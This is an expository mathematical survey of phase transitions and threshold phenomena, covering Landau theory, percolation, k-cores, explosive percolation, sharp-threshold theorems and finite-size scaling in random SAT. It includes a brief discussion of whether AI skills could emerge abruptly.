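The physicist Lev Landau simplified the problem by writing the cost, or free energy, as a polynomial in the order parameter m. Its coefficients depend smoothly on the control parameter, and a large system settles at its lowest point. If m and −m are equivalent, as they are for a magnet with no field applied, only even powers can appear. The simplest case is

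F(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u > 0.

The slope, m(r + um²), is zero at every minimum. For positive r the only minimum is at m = 0. For negative r that point becomes a hilltop, and two minima appear at

m = ±√(−r/u).

With u = 1, m is 0.1 at r = −0.01 and 0.2 at r = −0.04. The curve leaves zero vertically, but the transition is continuous because m passes through every small value as it rises.

For a jump, a second valley has to become the deepest while the one at zero still exists. A negative quartic term can create that valley, provided a positive sixth-order term stops F from falling forever:

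F(m) = (r/2)m² − (w/4)m⁴ + (v/6)m⁶, with w, v > 0.

The two valleys are equally deep when F and its slope are both zero at some m other than zero. These two conditions give m² = 3w/(4v) and r = 3w²/(16v). With w = v = 1 and r falling, the outer valley appears at r = 0.25 and becomes as deep as the central one at r = 0.1875. At that point the equilibrium jumps from m = 0 to m = 0.87, which makes the transition first-order.

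A system that can't cross the ridge between the valleys stays in the valley at zero until r falls to 0, then stays in the outer valley until r rises back to 0.25. This hysteresis appears because the system fails to reach equilibrium. At equilibrium, a first-order transition occurs at a single value of r.

The two cases also differ in how much warning they give before the transition. The curvature of F at m = 0 is r, and fluctuations grow as it shrinks. In the continuous case, the curvature falls to zero at the transition. In the first-order example, it is still 0.1875 at the jump, so fluctuations around m = 0 may give little sign that the jump is near. Lavie and colleagues draw this conclusion for a small model of learning in which the control parameter is the amount of training data.

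The height of the jump, √(3w/(4v)), shrinks as w decreases, and at w = 0 the transition is continuous again, with m = (−r/v)^(1/4). The sign of the quartic coefficient, which depends on the details of the system, therefore determines whether m jumps. If m and −m are not equivalent, F can also contain a cubic term, which generally produces a jump even when the quartic term is positive. Landau's method ignores fluctuations from place to place, so its exponents can be wrong. In the two-dimensional magnet, m grows as the power 1/8 of the distance from the transition, whereas Landau's method predicts 1/2.

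### Percolation

Percolation is the study of how connected clusters form as links are added at random. If each pair of n nodes is linked with probability c/n, a node has c neighbours on average. The order parameter S is the share of nodes in the largest cluster when n is very large.

Hartmann and Weigt, in *Introduction to graphs*, derive S from a consistency condition. A node lies outside the giant cluster only if all its neighbours do. In a large network of this kind short loops are rare, so the neighbours are effectively independent, and each is outside with probability 1 − S. The number of neighbours d follows a Poisson distribution with mean c. Adding up the cases gives

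1 − S = Σ e^(−c)(c^d/d!)(1 − S)^d = e^(−cS),

or S = 1 − e^(−cS). One solution is always S = 0. The right-hand side starts from zero with slope c and then bends downward, so it meets the line y = S a second time only if c is greater than 1.

| Mean degree c | Share in the giant cluster S |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 |

The threshold is exactly c = 1. Below it, the largest cluster grows only as the logarithm of n. In a network of a million nodes, the largest cluster contains fewer than a hundred nodes at c = 0.5 and about 800,000 at c = 2. Its share of the nodes, S, still rises continuously from zero, because S is approximately 2(c − 1) just above the threshold. Someone who sampled only c = 1 and c = 1.5 would see S go from zero to 58% and might well report a discontinuity.

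In the infinite limit of the same network, the probability that the largest cluster holds at least 1% of the nodes does jump, going from 0 to 1 at c ≈ 1.005, where S passes 0.01. Much like exact-match scoring, the 1% cutoff produces a jump even though the underlying quantity, S, is continuous.

### Structures that cannot start small

The 3-core of a network is the largest part of it in which every node has at least three neighbours within that part. One finds it by deleting every node with fewer than three neighbours, then every node that this leaves with fewer than three, and so on until no such nodes remain.

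*Computational Complexity, Phase Transitions, and Message-Passing for Community Detection* (2014) analyses it by following links outward from a node. Let q be the chance that a neighbour reached this way has at least two further neighbours supporting it in the same sense. The number of such supporters is Poisson with mean cq, so

q = 1 − e^(−cq)(1 + cq).

For small q the right-hand side is approximately (cq)²/2, which is much smaller than q, so at any fixed c no positive solution can be close to zero. As c increases, the curve rises until it touches the line y = q at c ≈ 3.35, where q is already 0.53. A node belongs to the 3-core if it has at least three supporters, as about 27% of nodes do at this point. Hartmann and Weigt found the same jump by simulating a network of 50,000 nodes. By contrast, the 2-core appears at c = 1 and grows as 2(c − 1)², even more gradually than the giant cluster.

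Once the 3-core exists it grows quickly, reaching 37% of nodes at c = 3.4. It emerges at a fold like those in feedback equations, where two solutions appear together and the gap between them grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. *The k-core and branching processes* credits the threshold to 1996 work by Pittel, Spencer and Wormald. It also describes another random-graph model in which the 3-core grows from zero without a jump, so the jump depends on how the network is built.

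Mutual dependence between networks can have a similar effect. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two random networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node has one partner in the other network, and works only if that partner works and the node belongs to the giant cluster of its own network. Removing some nodes breaks up one network. This disables partners in the other, which breaks up the first network further.

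If a share p of the nodes survives the initial damage and both networks have mean degree k, the share M still working when the cascade ends satisfies

M = p(1 − e^(−kM))².

The square appears because a node needs a connection in both networks. It again makes the right-hand side negligible for small M, so a small working cluster can't sustain itself. With no initial damage, a working cluster first exists at k ≈ 2.46 and already contains 51% of the nodes. With k = 4, removing 38% of nodes at random leaves 37% working, while removing 39% leaves essentially none. A single network with the same mean degree would keep a giant cluster until 75% of its nodes were removed.

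A small increase in damage can trigger this collapse, but the collapse itself can unfold slowly. Buldyrev and colleagues find that just past the threshold p_c, the number of stages in the cascade grows as 1/√(p_c − p), the same scaling as the time a system takes to pass a fold.

Several changes to the model remove the jump. The review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) reports that weak coupling between the networks makes the transition continuous. In *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016), Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues let nodes outside the giant cluster keep working if their own cluster is large enough. With randomly assigned partners, the transition is first-order if a working cluster needs at least three nodes, but continuous if two are enough. According to *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent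 networks* (2023), the transition is continuous when both the links and the dependencies are short, and abrupt when either kind spans the whole system. Real infrastructure could have either kind of transition, so the two-network model is a reason to check for abrupt collapse, but not evidence that a particular power grid would collapse that way.

### The explosive-percolation mistake

*Explosive percolation in random networks* (Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer, 2009) described a small change to the rule for adding links that seemed to turn ordinary percolation into a first-order transition. Under this "product rule", a computer draws two possible links at random at each step, multiplies the sizes of the two clusters that each link would join, and adds the link with the smaller product. This slows the growth of large clusters. The giant cluster appears only after about 0.888 links per node,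 compared with 0.5 under purely random linking, and then grows extremely fast.

Their evidence was the number of links needed for the largest cluster to grow from √n nodes to n/2. In simulations this was at most about 2n^(2/3). For a million nodes, that is at most about 20,000 links, added when the network already has nearly 900,000 links. As n grows, the number seems to shrink toward zero as a share of n, which would make the transition a jump. They called the evidence conclusive, and most of the papers that followed agreed.

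Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010) disagreed in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*. They used a similar rule that draws two pairs of nodes, picks the node in the smaller cluster from each pair, and links the two picked nodes. They concluded that the giant cluster grows as δ^β, where δ is the number of links per node beyond the threshold and β is about 1/18. The table compares this exponent with those of ordinary percolation and Landau's continuous case, with all constant factors set to 1.

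| Distance past threshold δ | β = 1 (ordinary percolation) | β = 1/2 (Landau) | β = 1/18 (modified rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.46 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.10 |

In a network of 10¹⁸ nodes, adding a single link changes δ by 10⁻¹⁸, so the first link past the threshold would already produce a cluster of about a tenth of the network. Da Costa and colleagues simulated two billion nodes and could show only that any jump was smaller than 0.05. They also solved a million equations for an infinite network, which lowered this limit to 0.005 but could not rule out a jump.

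The proof came from Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*. They objected that the earlier argument had assumed continuity at the outset, although its conclusion was right. Their theorem covers any rule that draws a fixed number of random nodes at each step and has to link at least two of them if all are in different clusters. It rests on two observations:

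- If a fixed share of the nodes is in clusters of size k or more, a giant cluster will form within a constant multiple of n/k steps. The rule will often draw all its nodes from these clusters, so it will have to merge some of them, and there are at most n/k to merge.
- A cluster of size about k has a reasonable chance of surviving untouched for n/k steps, because each step is unlikely to draw any of its nodes.

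Suppose the largest cluster in a network of n nodes did jump to a share δ of the network. Roughly n/k steps earlier, many nodes must have been in clusters of at least size k, since the remaining links were too few to assemble the large cluster from smaller pieces. Most of those clusters can't have been much larger than k, or the large cluster would have formed too early. A fixed share of all nodes was therefore in clusters of about size k, and some fixed fraction of those clusters survived until the jump. The same holds for each of a series of well-separated values of k. With enough such values, the surviving clusters would contain more than n nodes in total, which is impossible.

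The n^(2/3) pattern must therefore fail in large enough networks, where the growth from √n to n/2 takes a number of links proportional to n. The proven lower bound on the constant of proportionality is extremely small, so the theorem is consistent with all the simulation results. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that can pick links from anywhere in the network, instead of choosing among a few randomly drawn nodes. If a rule always joins the two smallest clusters, a network of 2²⁰ nodes (about a million) reaches a stage with 1,024 clusters of 1,024 nodes each. Another 1,022 links then leave two clusters, each with half the nodes. As n increases, the number of links in this final stage grows only as √n, so the rule produces a real jump.

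Later simulations explain why the product rule appeared to produce a jump. Li, Wang and Deng (2023), in *Explosive Percolation Obeys Standard Finite-Size Scaling in an Event-based Ensemble*, measured each run relative to its own largest single-step increase. At that moment, the largest cluster's share of the n nodes falls as n^(−0.065). A tenfold larger network reduces the apparent jump by only 14%, and halving it takes a network about 43,000 times as large. The point of fastest growth also varies between runs, so at a fixed number of links some runs have passed it and others have not. Mixing these runs produces two separate peaks in the cluster sizes, a pattern that usually suggests a first-order transition. *Explosive percolation in finite dimensions* (2024) confirms that the transition is continuous for the product rule, and for a version that adds cluster sizes instead of multiplying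 them, in every dimension it examined.

### When a phase transition implies a jump

Anyone claiming that a phase transition has a jump must first specify the order parameter and the path through the control parameters. Below a magnet's critical temperature, its magnetisation jumps when the applied field reverses. This jump shrinks as the temperature rises toward the critical point, where it vanishes. With no applied field, the magnetisation grows continuously from zero as the magnet cools below the critical temperature. Both changes are phase transitions, so an experimenter can't tell from that term alone whether to expect a jump.

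The next step is to establish whether the new state can exist at arbitrarily small size. The giant cluster can start small because one link is enough to join it, but the 3-core can't because each member needs links to at least three others in the core. A derived equation can show this directly. Without one, an analyst has to measure systems of very different sizes to check that the apparent jump approaches a fixed height as the system grows, rather than slowly shrinking. The sizes may have to span a very large range, as in explosive percolation.

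The distinction may matter little, though, to someone managing a single network of a million nodes. Under the product rule, adding about 2% more links can increase the size of its largest cluster from a thousand nodes to half a million, whether or not the transition has a jump in the infinite limit.

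## Sharp threshold theorems for random graphs

The share of nodes in the largest cluster can take any value from 0 to 1, but a network either has or lacks many other properties, such as being connected or containing a triangle. When the links are random, the probability that a network has such a property rises smoothly as links become more common. Several theorems limit how fast or slowly this probability can rise, and they assume very little about the property.

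The standard setting is the random network of the earlier sections, G(n,p), in which each of the N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes is linked independently with probability p. A property of the network is monotone if adding links can never destroy it. Being connected is monotone, but having an odd number of links is not. A property is non-trivial if the network with no links lacks it and the network with every link has it. The probability that G(n,p) has a given non-trivial monotone property is a polynomial in p that rises strictly from 0 to 1 (Markbreit 2026, *Percolation on Finite Graphs*, notes from a course by Michael Krivelevich). This probability therefore cannot jump in a finite network, but its transition window may be narrow.

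### Every monotone property has a threshold

Bollobás and Thomason proved in *Threshold functions* (1987) that every non-trivial monotone property has a threshold p\*, meaning its probability tends to 0 if p is much smaller than p\* and to 1 if p is much larger. Perkins gives a short modern proof.

Suppose the property has probability ε at some p. Draw K independent networks from G(n,p) on the same nodes and lay them on top of one another, keeping every link that appears in any of them. A pair stays unlinked only if all K layers leave it unlinked, so the combined network is a random graph with link probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is at most Kp. Because the property is monotone, the combined network has it whenever at least one layer does. All K layers lack it with probability (1 − ε)^K, so

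probability at Kp ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^K.

With ε = 10% and K = 22, the right-hand side is 90%. For any monotone property of a random graph, a 22-fold increase in p is therefore enough to raise the property's probability from 10% to 90%. The factor of 22 can barely be lowered, because in a large network the probability of having at least one link rises from 10% to 90% only when p increases by a factor of 21.9.

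To prove the theorem, let p\* be the point where the probability is one half. At Kp\* the probability is at least 1 − 2^(−K), which approaches 1 as K grows. Applying the same inequality from p\*/K up to p\* shows that the probability at p\*/K is at most about 0.69/K.

### Triangles and connected networks

A threshold can be coarse even if p only has to grow by a constant factor to cross the window. In the triangle example from the first section, the chance of a triangle at p = c/n approaches 1 − exp(−c³/6), and p must grow about 2.8-fold to cross the window at every network size. The expected number of triangles must grow 21.9-fold, just as the expected number of links does in the single-link case. Since the expected number of triangles is proportional to p³, p must grow by the cube root of 21.9, or about 2.8.

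More complicated patterns behave similarly. Four nodes that are all linked to one another have six links between them, so the factor is 21.9^(1/6), or 1.7. Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman (2018), in *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms*, describe a complication that arises when the pattern also has a "tail", a fifth node linked to one of the four. When such foursomes first appear in a network of a million nodes, each node has about 100 links, so almost any foursome has many tails. The tail therefore makes practically no difference to the threshold, which depends on the densest part of the pattern.

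Connectivity has a sharp threshold. A network cannot be connected if it has an isolated node, which is a node with no links. At p = (ln n + c)/n, the number of isolated nodes approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean about e^(−c), so the chance that there are none approaches exp(−e^(−c)). This is also the limiting chance that the network is connected. By this stage the giant cluster has absorbed nearly everything else. If links arrive one at a time, with probability approaching 1 the link that reaches the last isolated node also connects the whole network.

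The chance of being connected is 10% at c = −0.83 and 90% at c = 2.25, so the window is 3.08/n wide. The threshold is at about (ln n)/n, so the window narrows relative to the threshold as n grows. The table uses these limiting formulas to give the average number of links per node at the 10% and 90% points.

| Nodes | Contains a triangle | Is connected | Connectivity window as a share of ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
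| 1,000 | 0.86 to 2.40 | 6.1 to 9.2 | 45% |
| 1 million | 0.86 to 2.40 | 13.0 to 16.1 | 22% |
| 1 trillion | 0.86 to 2.40 | 26.8 to 29.9 | 11% |

The triangle window is half as wide as the connectivity window in absolute terms, but connectivity counts as sharp because its threshold grows relative to 1/n while its window stays proportional to 1/n. The sharpening is very slow, since halving the relative width requires squaring the number of nodes. A threshold that is sharp in theory can therefore have quite a wide window in a network of realistic size.

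### Why symmetry sharpens a threshold

The slope of the probability curve equals the sum of the influences of all the links, a result known as the Margulis–Russo formula. The influence of a link is the chance that its presence or absence decides whether the network has the property when all the other links are drawn at random.

The proof takes a few lines. Give each possible link i its own probability pᵢ. The network has the property either because it would have it even without link i, which has some probability aᵢ, or because link i is present and decisive, which has probability pᵢbᵢ, where bᵢ is the influence. Neither aᵢ nor bᵢ depends on pᵢ, so the total probability P = aᵢ + pᵢbᵢ rises at rate bᵢ as pᵢ increases. When every pᵢ equals p and they all rise together, the chain rule adds these rates:

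dP/dp = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N.

The formula also holds for coins or any other independent elements. In the earlier trial of ten thousand coins, the slope near p = 1/3 is 85 (8.5 percentage points per 0.001), so each coin has an influence of 0.0085. If a single coin decided the result, its influence would be 1 and the others would have none, so the slope would be 1 however many coins there were.

A sharp threshold requires a large total influence spread over many elements. An elementary argument shows only that the total at p = 1/2 is at least 4P(1 − P), which would allow each of N elements an influence of about 1/N. In 1988 Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that the influences cannot all be this small, because at least one must be κP(1 − P)(ln N)/N or more, where κ is a fixed positive constant. Later work extended the result to other values of p.

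Symmetry extends this statement from one element to all of them. A property is symmetric if any element can take the place of any other through a relabelling that leaves the property unchanged. Graph properties such as connectivity are symmetric because the names of the nodes don't matter. All the elements of a symmetric property have equal influence, so their total influence is at least κP(1 − P) ln N. Dividing by P(1 − P) shows that the log-odds rise by at least κ ln N per unit of p. As with the logistic curve, the 10%-to-90% window is therefore at most ln 81/(κ ln N) wide, which shrinks to zero as N grows.

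Friedgut and Kalai (1996) proved this result in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*. They measure the window in p itself, rather than as a fraction of the threshold, so the title doesn't contradict the triangle calculation. For a million nodes, 1/ln N is about 0.04, while the chance of a triangle reaches 90% by p = 0.0000024. The theorem is true of triangles, but its bound on the window is too wide to be useful for them.

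The guarantee does carry over to relative width in some cases. According to *Between the Semi-Random Process and G(n,p)* (2026), a symmetric monotone property has a sharp threshold in the relative sense if its critical p falls more slowly than any fixed power of n. Both 1/n and (ln n)/n fall too quickly for this result to apply, so the sharpness of connectivity needs a different explanation. *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* (2019) traces the difficulty to the main inequality behind the 1988 theorem, which is ineffective when p is small. The paper proves a replacement inequality for properties that no small set of elements strongly affects.

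### What a coarse threshold implies

Friedgut (1999), in *Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-sat problem*, studied which properties have coarse thresholds when p is small. If a threshold is coarse, its window stays a fixed fraction of p, so p times the slope can't be large throughout the window. By the Margulis–Russo formula, that product is the average number of links present whose removal would destroy the property, so only a few links are decisive at a time. Friedgut proved that a property with a coarse threshold is almost the same as containing at least one graph from a list of graphs whose sizes stay bounded as n grows.

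In an appendix to the same paper, Jean Bourgain proved a weaker version that doesn't need symmetry. If the threshold is coarse, the presence of some small set of elements noticeably raises the chance of the property. Hamed Hatami's *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010) generalises both results. It approximates the property by one that depends on a bounded number of elements on average, though which elements matter can vary from case to case. With a total influence of 1 and an allowed error of 10%, the bound is e^(10¹²), so the theorem explains the source of coarseness, but the bound is too large to use for a real system.

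Take a million-node random network with just enough links to have an even chance of containing a triangle, and suppose it doesn't contain one. Adding 10% more links at random creates a triangle about 20% of the time, and this figure is the same for larger networks. Adding three links that form a triangle always works. Now take a network with an even chance of being connected, and suppose it isn't. Adding 10% more links at random connects it about 69% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the network grows. Adding one triangle at a random position almost never connects it, because the triangle is very unlikely to touch the node that is cut off from the rest.

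*A Sharp Threshold for Random Graphs with a Monochromatic Triangle in Every Edge Coloring* (Friedgut, Rödl and colleagues, 2018) applies a version of this test to a much harder property. A network has this property if every red-blue colouring of its links contains a triangle of a single colour. They proved that the threshold is sharp and lies at ĉ/√n, where ĉ stays between two positive constants. Their method can't determine ĉ, or even show that it settles to a fixed value as n grows.

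The same paper shows that coarse thresholds can occur only where p is within a constant factor of n^(−1/ρ) for some rational number ρ. The connectivity threshold, (ln n)/n, doesn't fit this form because of the logarithm, so its location alone shows that it is sharp.

### Where thresholds lie

A separate line of work concerns only the threshold's location. A lower bound is usually easy to find. It comes from a list of sets of links, chosen so that every network with the property contains at least one set on the list. If the expected number of listed sets that appear is at most one half, the property has at most an even chance of appearing. The largest p for which some list meets this condition is the expectation threshold q, so the critical point p_c is at least q.

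In 2006 Kahn and Kalai conjectured that p_c is never far above q either. They were bold enough to add that "It would probably be more sensible to conjecture that it is not true." Park and Pham (2022), in *A Proof of the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*, proved it. For every monotone property,

q ≤ p_c ≤ C·q·ln(2ℓ),

where C is a universal constant and ℓ is the size of the largest minimal set, meaning a set of links that produces the property but would fail to if it lost any one of them.

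The logarithm is sometimes necessary. A perfect matching divides all the nodes into linked pairs. In a million-node network with an average of three links per node, the expected number of perfect matchings is about 10^21,400. But about 50,000 nodes are isolated, meaning they have no links, so a perfect matching is practically impossible. The average is huge because extremely rare networks contain enormously many matchings. The expectation threshold is of order 1/n, but the true threshold is about (ln n)/n, where the last isolated nodes disappear.

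Park and Pham's theorem bounds the location of a threshold but doesn't show whether the threshold is sharp. The same inequality covers triangles, whose threshold is coarse, and perfect matchings, whose threshold is sharp. However, a bound on location can help prove sharpness when combined with Friedgut's theorem. Perkins describes a case involving Latin squares, grids in which no symbol repeats in any row or column. Each cell has a random list of allowed symbols, and the threshold concerns whether a Latin square can be built from these lists. Mathematicians proved that this threshold was sharp while they still knew its location only roughly.

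A stronger form of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, on when a random network contains a given graph, would allow a lower bound based only on counts of that graph's subgraphs. In *Fractional expectation thresholds and the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture*, Tran (2026) proved this stronger form for trees and for graphs whose average number of links per node is at least the logarithm of the maximum number. For other graphs, Tran's bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

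### A system of interacting skills

These theorems might explain why an AI system could suddenly become able to do a complicated task, if the skills involved meet the theorems' assumptions. Suppose the task draws on N skills, each of which a model has learned with probability p, and that certain combinations of skills are enough to do it. The skills then correspond to the links in a random graph. Perkins relays a rule of thumb that a threshold will be sharp unless a few elements nearly decide the property. This is sensible for random graphs, where independence and symmetry hold by construction, but applying it to skills would need evidence that both also hold for what a model learns in training.

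Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, since all of a model's skills come from the same data and the same training run. Suppose a task needs at least a third of ten thousand skills. If the skills are independent, the window is 0.012 wide in p, as it was for the coins. If instead p varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, because some runs go better than others, the window is about 0.13 wide, and adding skills does not narrow it. *Thresholds for geometric graphs* (2026) studies graphs whose links are dependent because they are determined by the nodes' positions in space. Whether these graphs have a threshold at all depends on the space, and mathematicians know little about when the threshold is sharp. Researchers could test independence in neural networks by training many models with the same compute but different random starting points, then checking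 whether the skills vary together.

Some results don't require the skills to be equally easy to learn. *Non-uniform Kahn-Kalai, spread, variants, and applications* (2026) reports that Park and Pham's theorem also holds when elements have different probabilities. That extension is about where the threshold lies, so it can't replace symmetry in the argument for sharpness.

Monotonicity requires that learning another skill never makes the model worse at the task. It would fail if, for example, a model learned a shortcut that replaced a correct method. Without monotonicity there may be no threshold. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the chance of an odd number of heads in 100 flips is already 43% at p = 0.01, then stays close to 50% until p is nearly 1. Small violations may not matter much. *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems* (Lifshitz, 2018) extends Friedgut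 and Kalai's theorem to properties that are almost monotone and have a much weaker kind of symmetry.

One dominant skill can also prevent a sharp threshold. Suppose the task needs a third of the ten thousand skills and also one particular skill, such as understanding the instructions. The chance of success rises from almost zero at p = 0.32 to 35% at p = 0.35. After that it roughly equals p, so it reaches 90% only at p = 0.9. The curve has a steep section, but the threshold is coarse however many other skills there are.

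Tasks that need only a few skills also have coarse thresholds, even without symmetry. Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman proved that if every minimal set of sufficient skills has at most k elements, the probability of success divided by p^k never increases as p rises. Going from 10% to 90% success therefore requires p to grow by a factor of at least 9^(1/k), which is 2.1 for three skills and 1.08 for thirty. The bound is exact when a task needs one fixed set of k skills, which is the all-or-nothing calculation behind exact-match scoring. Needing many skills makes a sharp threshold possible but doesn't guarantee one, as in the example of the dominant skill.

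Measuring each skill's influence would be a more direct check than counting skills. If researchers could remove or restore individual skills in trained models, they could measure how often each one changes the result. If the skills are independent, the sum of these influences is the slope in p. Converting this to a slope in compute also requires knowing how fast p rises with compute. For example, with ten thousand independent skills, the window is 0.012 wide. If p rises by 0.01 for every tenfold increase in compute, a model family would need about 16 times as much compute to cross it.

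## How wide the transition is in finite systems

A sharp-threshold theorem guarantees that the transition window narrows as a system grows, but usually gives little idea how fast. Perkins notes that mathematicians have no general principle for the rate, which depends on the details of each property. Physicists face a similar problem when they simulate a magnet or a lattice, because a computer can hold only a finite one. They use finite-size scaling, the study of how a transition's location and width change with system size.

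### Percolation on a lattice

In site percolation on a triangular lattice L sites wide and L high, each site is open with probability p, independently of the others. The lattice "percolates" if a path of open sites joins its left and right edges. A very large lattice almost never percolates when p is below p_c = 1/2 and almost always does when p is above it.

Just below the threshold, the open sites form clusters of limited extent. Physicists call the typical width of the largest ones the correlation length, ξ. It grows as p approaches p_c:

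ξ ≈ |p − p_c|^(−ν), with ν = 4/3 in two dimensions,

leaving out a constant factor. At p = 0.49 the formula gives a ξ of about 460 sites. A lattice 10,000 sites wide is much larger than these clusters and almost never percolates, but a single cluster can easily span a lattice 100 sites wide. The outcome therefore stays uncertain as long as ξ is at least as large as L. Setting ξ = L gives the distance from p_c to the edge of the window:

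|p − p_c| ≈ L^(−1/ν) = L^(−3/4).

The width of the window scales as L^(-3/4), which is 0.18 for L = 10, 0.032 for L = 100 and 0.0056 for L = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in L narrows the window by a factor of 10^(3/4), or about 5.6.

The argument also predicts how the curves for different sizes are related. If only the ratio of L to ξ matters, the chance of percolating depends on p and L through the single quantity

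y = L^(1/ν)(p − p_c).

A lattice with L = 100 at p = 0.52 should then percolate about as often as one with L = 1,000 at p = 0.5036. The curves get steeper as L grows and cross near p_c when plotted against p, but they fall on one curve when plotted against y. An analyst who doesn't know p_c and ν can estimate them by finding the values that make the curves coincide.

### How fast different windows narrow

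Random networks and coin trials have no length, so their size is the number of parts, N. A two-dimensional lattice of side L has N = L² sites, and its transition window shrinks as N^(−3/8). The table compares this rate with others, leaving out constant factors.

| System | Window relative to its location | Narrowing when N grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| First-order transition in d dimensions | N^(−1), or L^(−d) | 100 times |
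| Majority vote, or any fixed pass mark for coins | N^(−1/2) | 10 times |
| Two-dimensional percolation | N^(−3/8), or L^(−3/4) | 5.6 times |
| Giant component of a random network | N^(−1/3) | 4.6 times |
| Random 2-SAT | N^(−1/3) | 4.6 times |

The connectivity window narrows more slowly than any of these, by a factor of only 1.3 between a million nodes and a hundred million.

The first row follows from the earlier model of a system with two competing states. The probability of finding the system in state B was a logistic curve of steepness N, so its 10%-to-90% window is 4.39/N wide. A d-dimensional block of side L has N = L^d parts, so its window narrows as L^(−d). In three dimensions, a block ten times as wide has a window a thousand times narrower. This rate applies when the parts are identical. Randomness in how a system is assembled can widen the window, even if the order parameter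 jumps.

The width of the giant component's transition can be estimated by comparing two cluster sizes. Exactly at the threshold, where nodes have one link on average, the largest clusters in a network of n nodes contain about n^(2/3) nodes. Slightly above it, at 1 + ε links per node, the giant component has about 2εn nodes. It stands out from the other clusters only once 2εn exceeds n^(2/3), so ε has to be of order n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million nodes and 0.001 for a billion.

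Random 2-SAT is a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and m randomly chosen clauses, each a condition such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The puzzle is satisfiable if some assignment of values meets every condition. For large n, the probability of this drops from near one to near zero around m/n = 1. *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition* (Bollobás, Borgs and colleagues, 2001) proved that the range of m/n over which the drop occurs has a width of order n^(−1/3), and that the exponents it determined match those of the random network. Perkins explains the resemblance by noting that each clause amounts to an implication (if x₁ is false, then x₂ must be false), and that whether the puzzle has a solution depends on how the implications link up into connected components.

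### Rounding and shift

In a finite system, the transition spreads over a window, which physicists call rounding, and its midpoint may also lie away from the limiting threshold, which they call a shift. *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* (Wilson, 2002) cites experiments in which about 91% of large random 2-SAT puzzles are satisfiable when m/n is exactly 1. The 50% point therefore lies above 1 and moves down towards it as n grows.

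Misjudging the shift puts the threshold in the wrong place. *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction* (Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues, 1993) studied random 3-SAT, which has three variables in each clause, and fitted the 50% point by 4.17 + 3.1n^(−2/3). This falls from 4.84 clauses per variable at n = 10 to 4.31 at n = 100. Crawford and Auton had fitted 4.24 + 6/n. The two formulas never differ by more than about 0.05 over that range, but they imply different limits, 4.17 and 4.24, and both are lower than the value of about 4.27 given in *2+p-SAT* (Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues, 1999).

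Rounding can also come from averaging over many systems that each change abruptly. For example, when links are added one at a time to a random network, a single link almost always takes the 3-core, described earlier, from nothing to a fixed share of all the nodes. But the number of links needed varies from one network to the next. Wilson proved that for n nodes this variation is at least of order √n links, which for a million nodes means a thousand links out of about 1.7 million, up to a constant factor. A graph of how often a 3-core exists at a given number of links therefore rises smoothly, although the 3-core appears abruptly in the individual networks.

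### The exponent of random 3-SAT

Kirkpatrick and Selman (1994) used finite-size scaling in *Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random boolean expressions* to measure how fast the k-SAT window narrows as the number of variables n grows, where k is the number of variables per clause. The exponent ν is defined here in terms of n instead of a length, so the window's relative width shrinks as n^(−1/ν).

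In their 1993 paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues generated 10,000 random puzzles for each data point, with at most 100 variables for 3-SAT, and used a search program to test which were satisfiable. The curves for different sizes crossed near 4.17 clauses per variable. They then adjusted ν until the rescaled curves had matching slopes, and got 1.5 ± 0.1, which means the window shrinks as n^(−2/3). For clauses of four, five and six variables they got 1.25, 1.1 and 1.05, so ν seemed to approach 1 as clauses got longer. They called the error bars subjective because the bars showed only the range over which the fit looked good. Monasson and colleagues later used puzzles of up to 250 variables and again found 1.5 for 3-SAT.

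Wilson then proved that ν is at least 2 for every fixed clause length, if a single exponent describes the window. The window can't shrink faster than n^(−1/2), so none of the estimates for clauses of three or more variables can be right in the limit of large n.

The proof relies on clauses that Wilson calls bystanders. A clause is a bystander if one of its variables appears nowhere else in the puzzle. Setting that variable to the right value satisfies the clause without affecting any other, so the clause doesn't affect whether the puzzle has a solution. The proof starts with a random puzzle that has somewhat more clauses than the threshold and keeps a random selection of them. Whether the selection is satisfiable depends only on the clauses in it that were not bystanders in the original puzzle. If bystanders make up a fixed share of all the clauses, the number of non-bystanders in the selection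 varies by about √n from one draw to the next. Adding far fewer than √n clauses to the selection is a small change compared with this variation, so it can't change the chance of a solution by much.

The same effect limits a coin trial, but it is less obvious here. If each possible clause appeared independently with a fixed probability, the total number of clauses would vary by about √n, and the bound would follow immediately. The experiments fixed the number of clauses, which removed that variation, and some properties have a much sharper threshold under that condition. Wilson's example is the property of having at most 4.2n clauses, whose window is one clause wide. Before the proof, experiments and informal arguments had suggested that satisfiability might be another such property.

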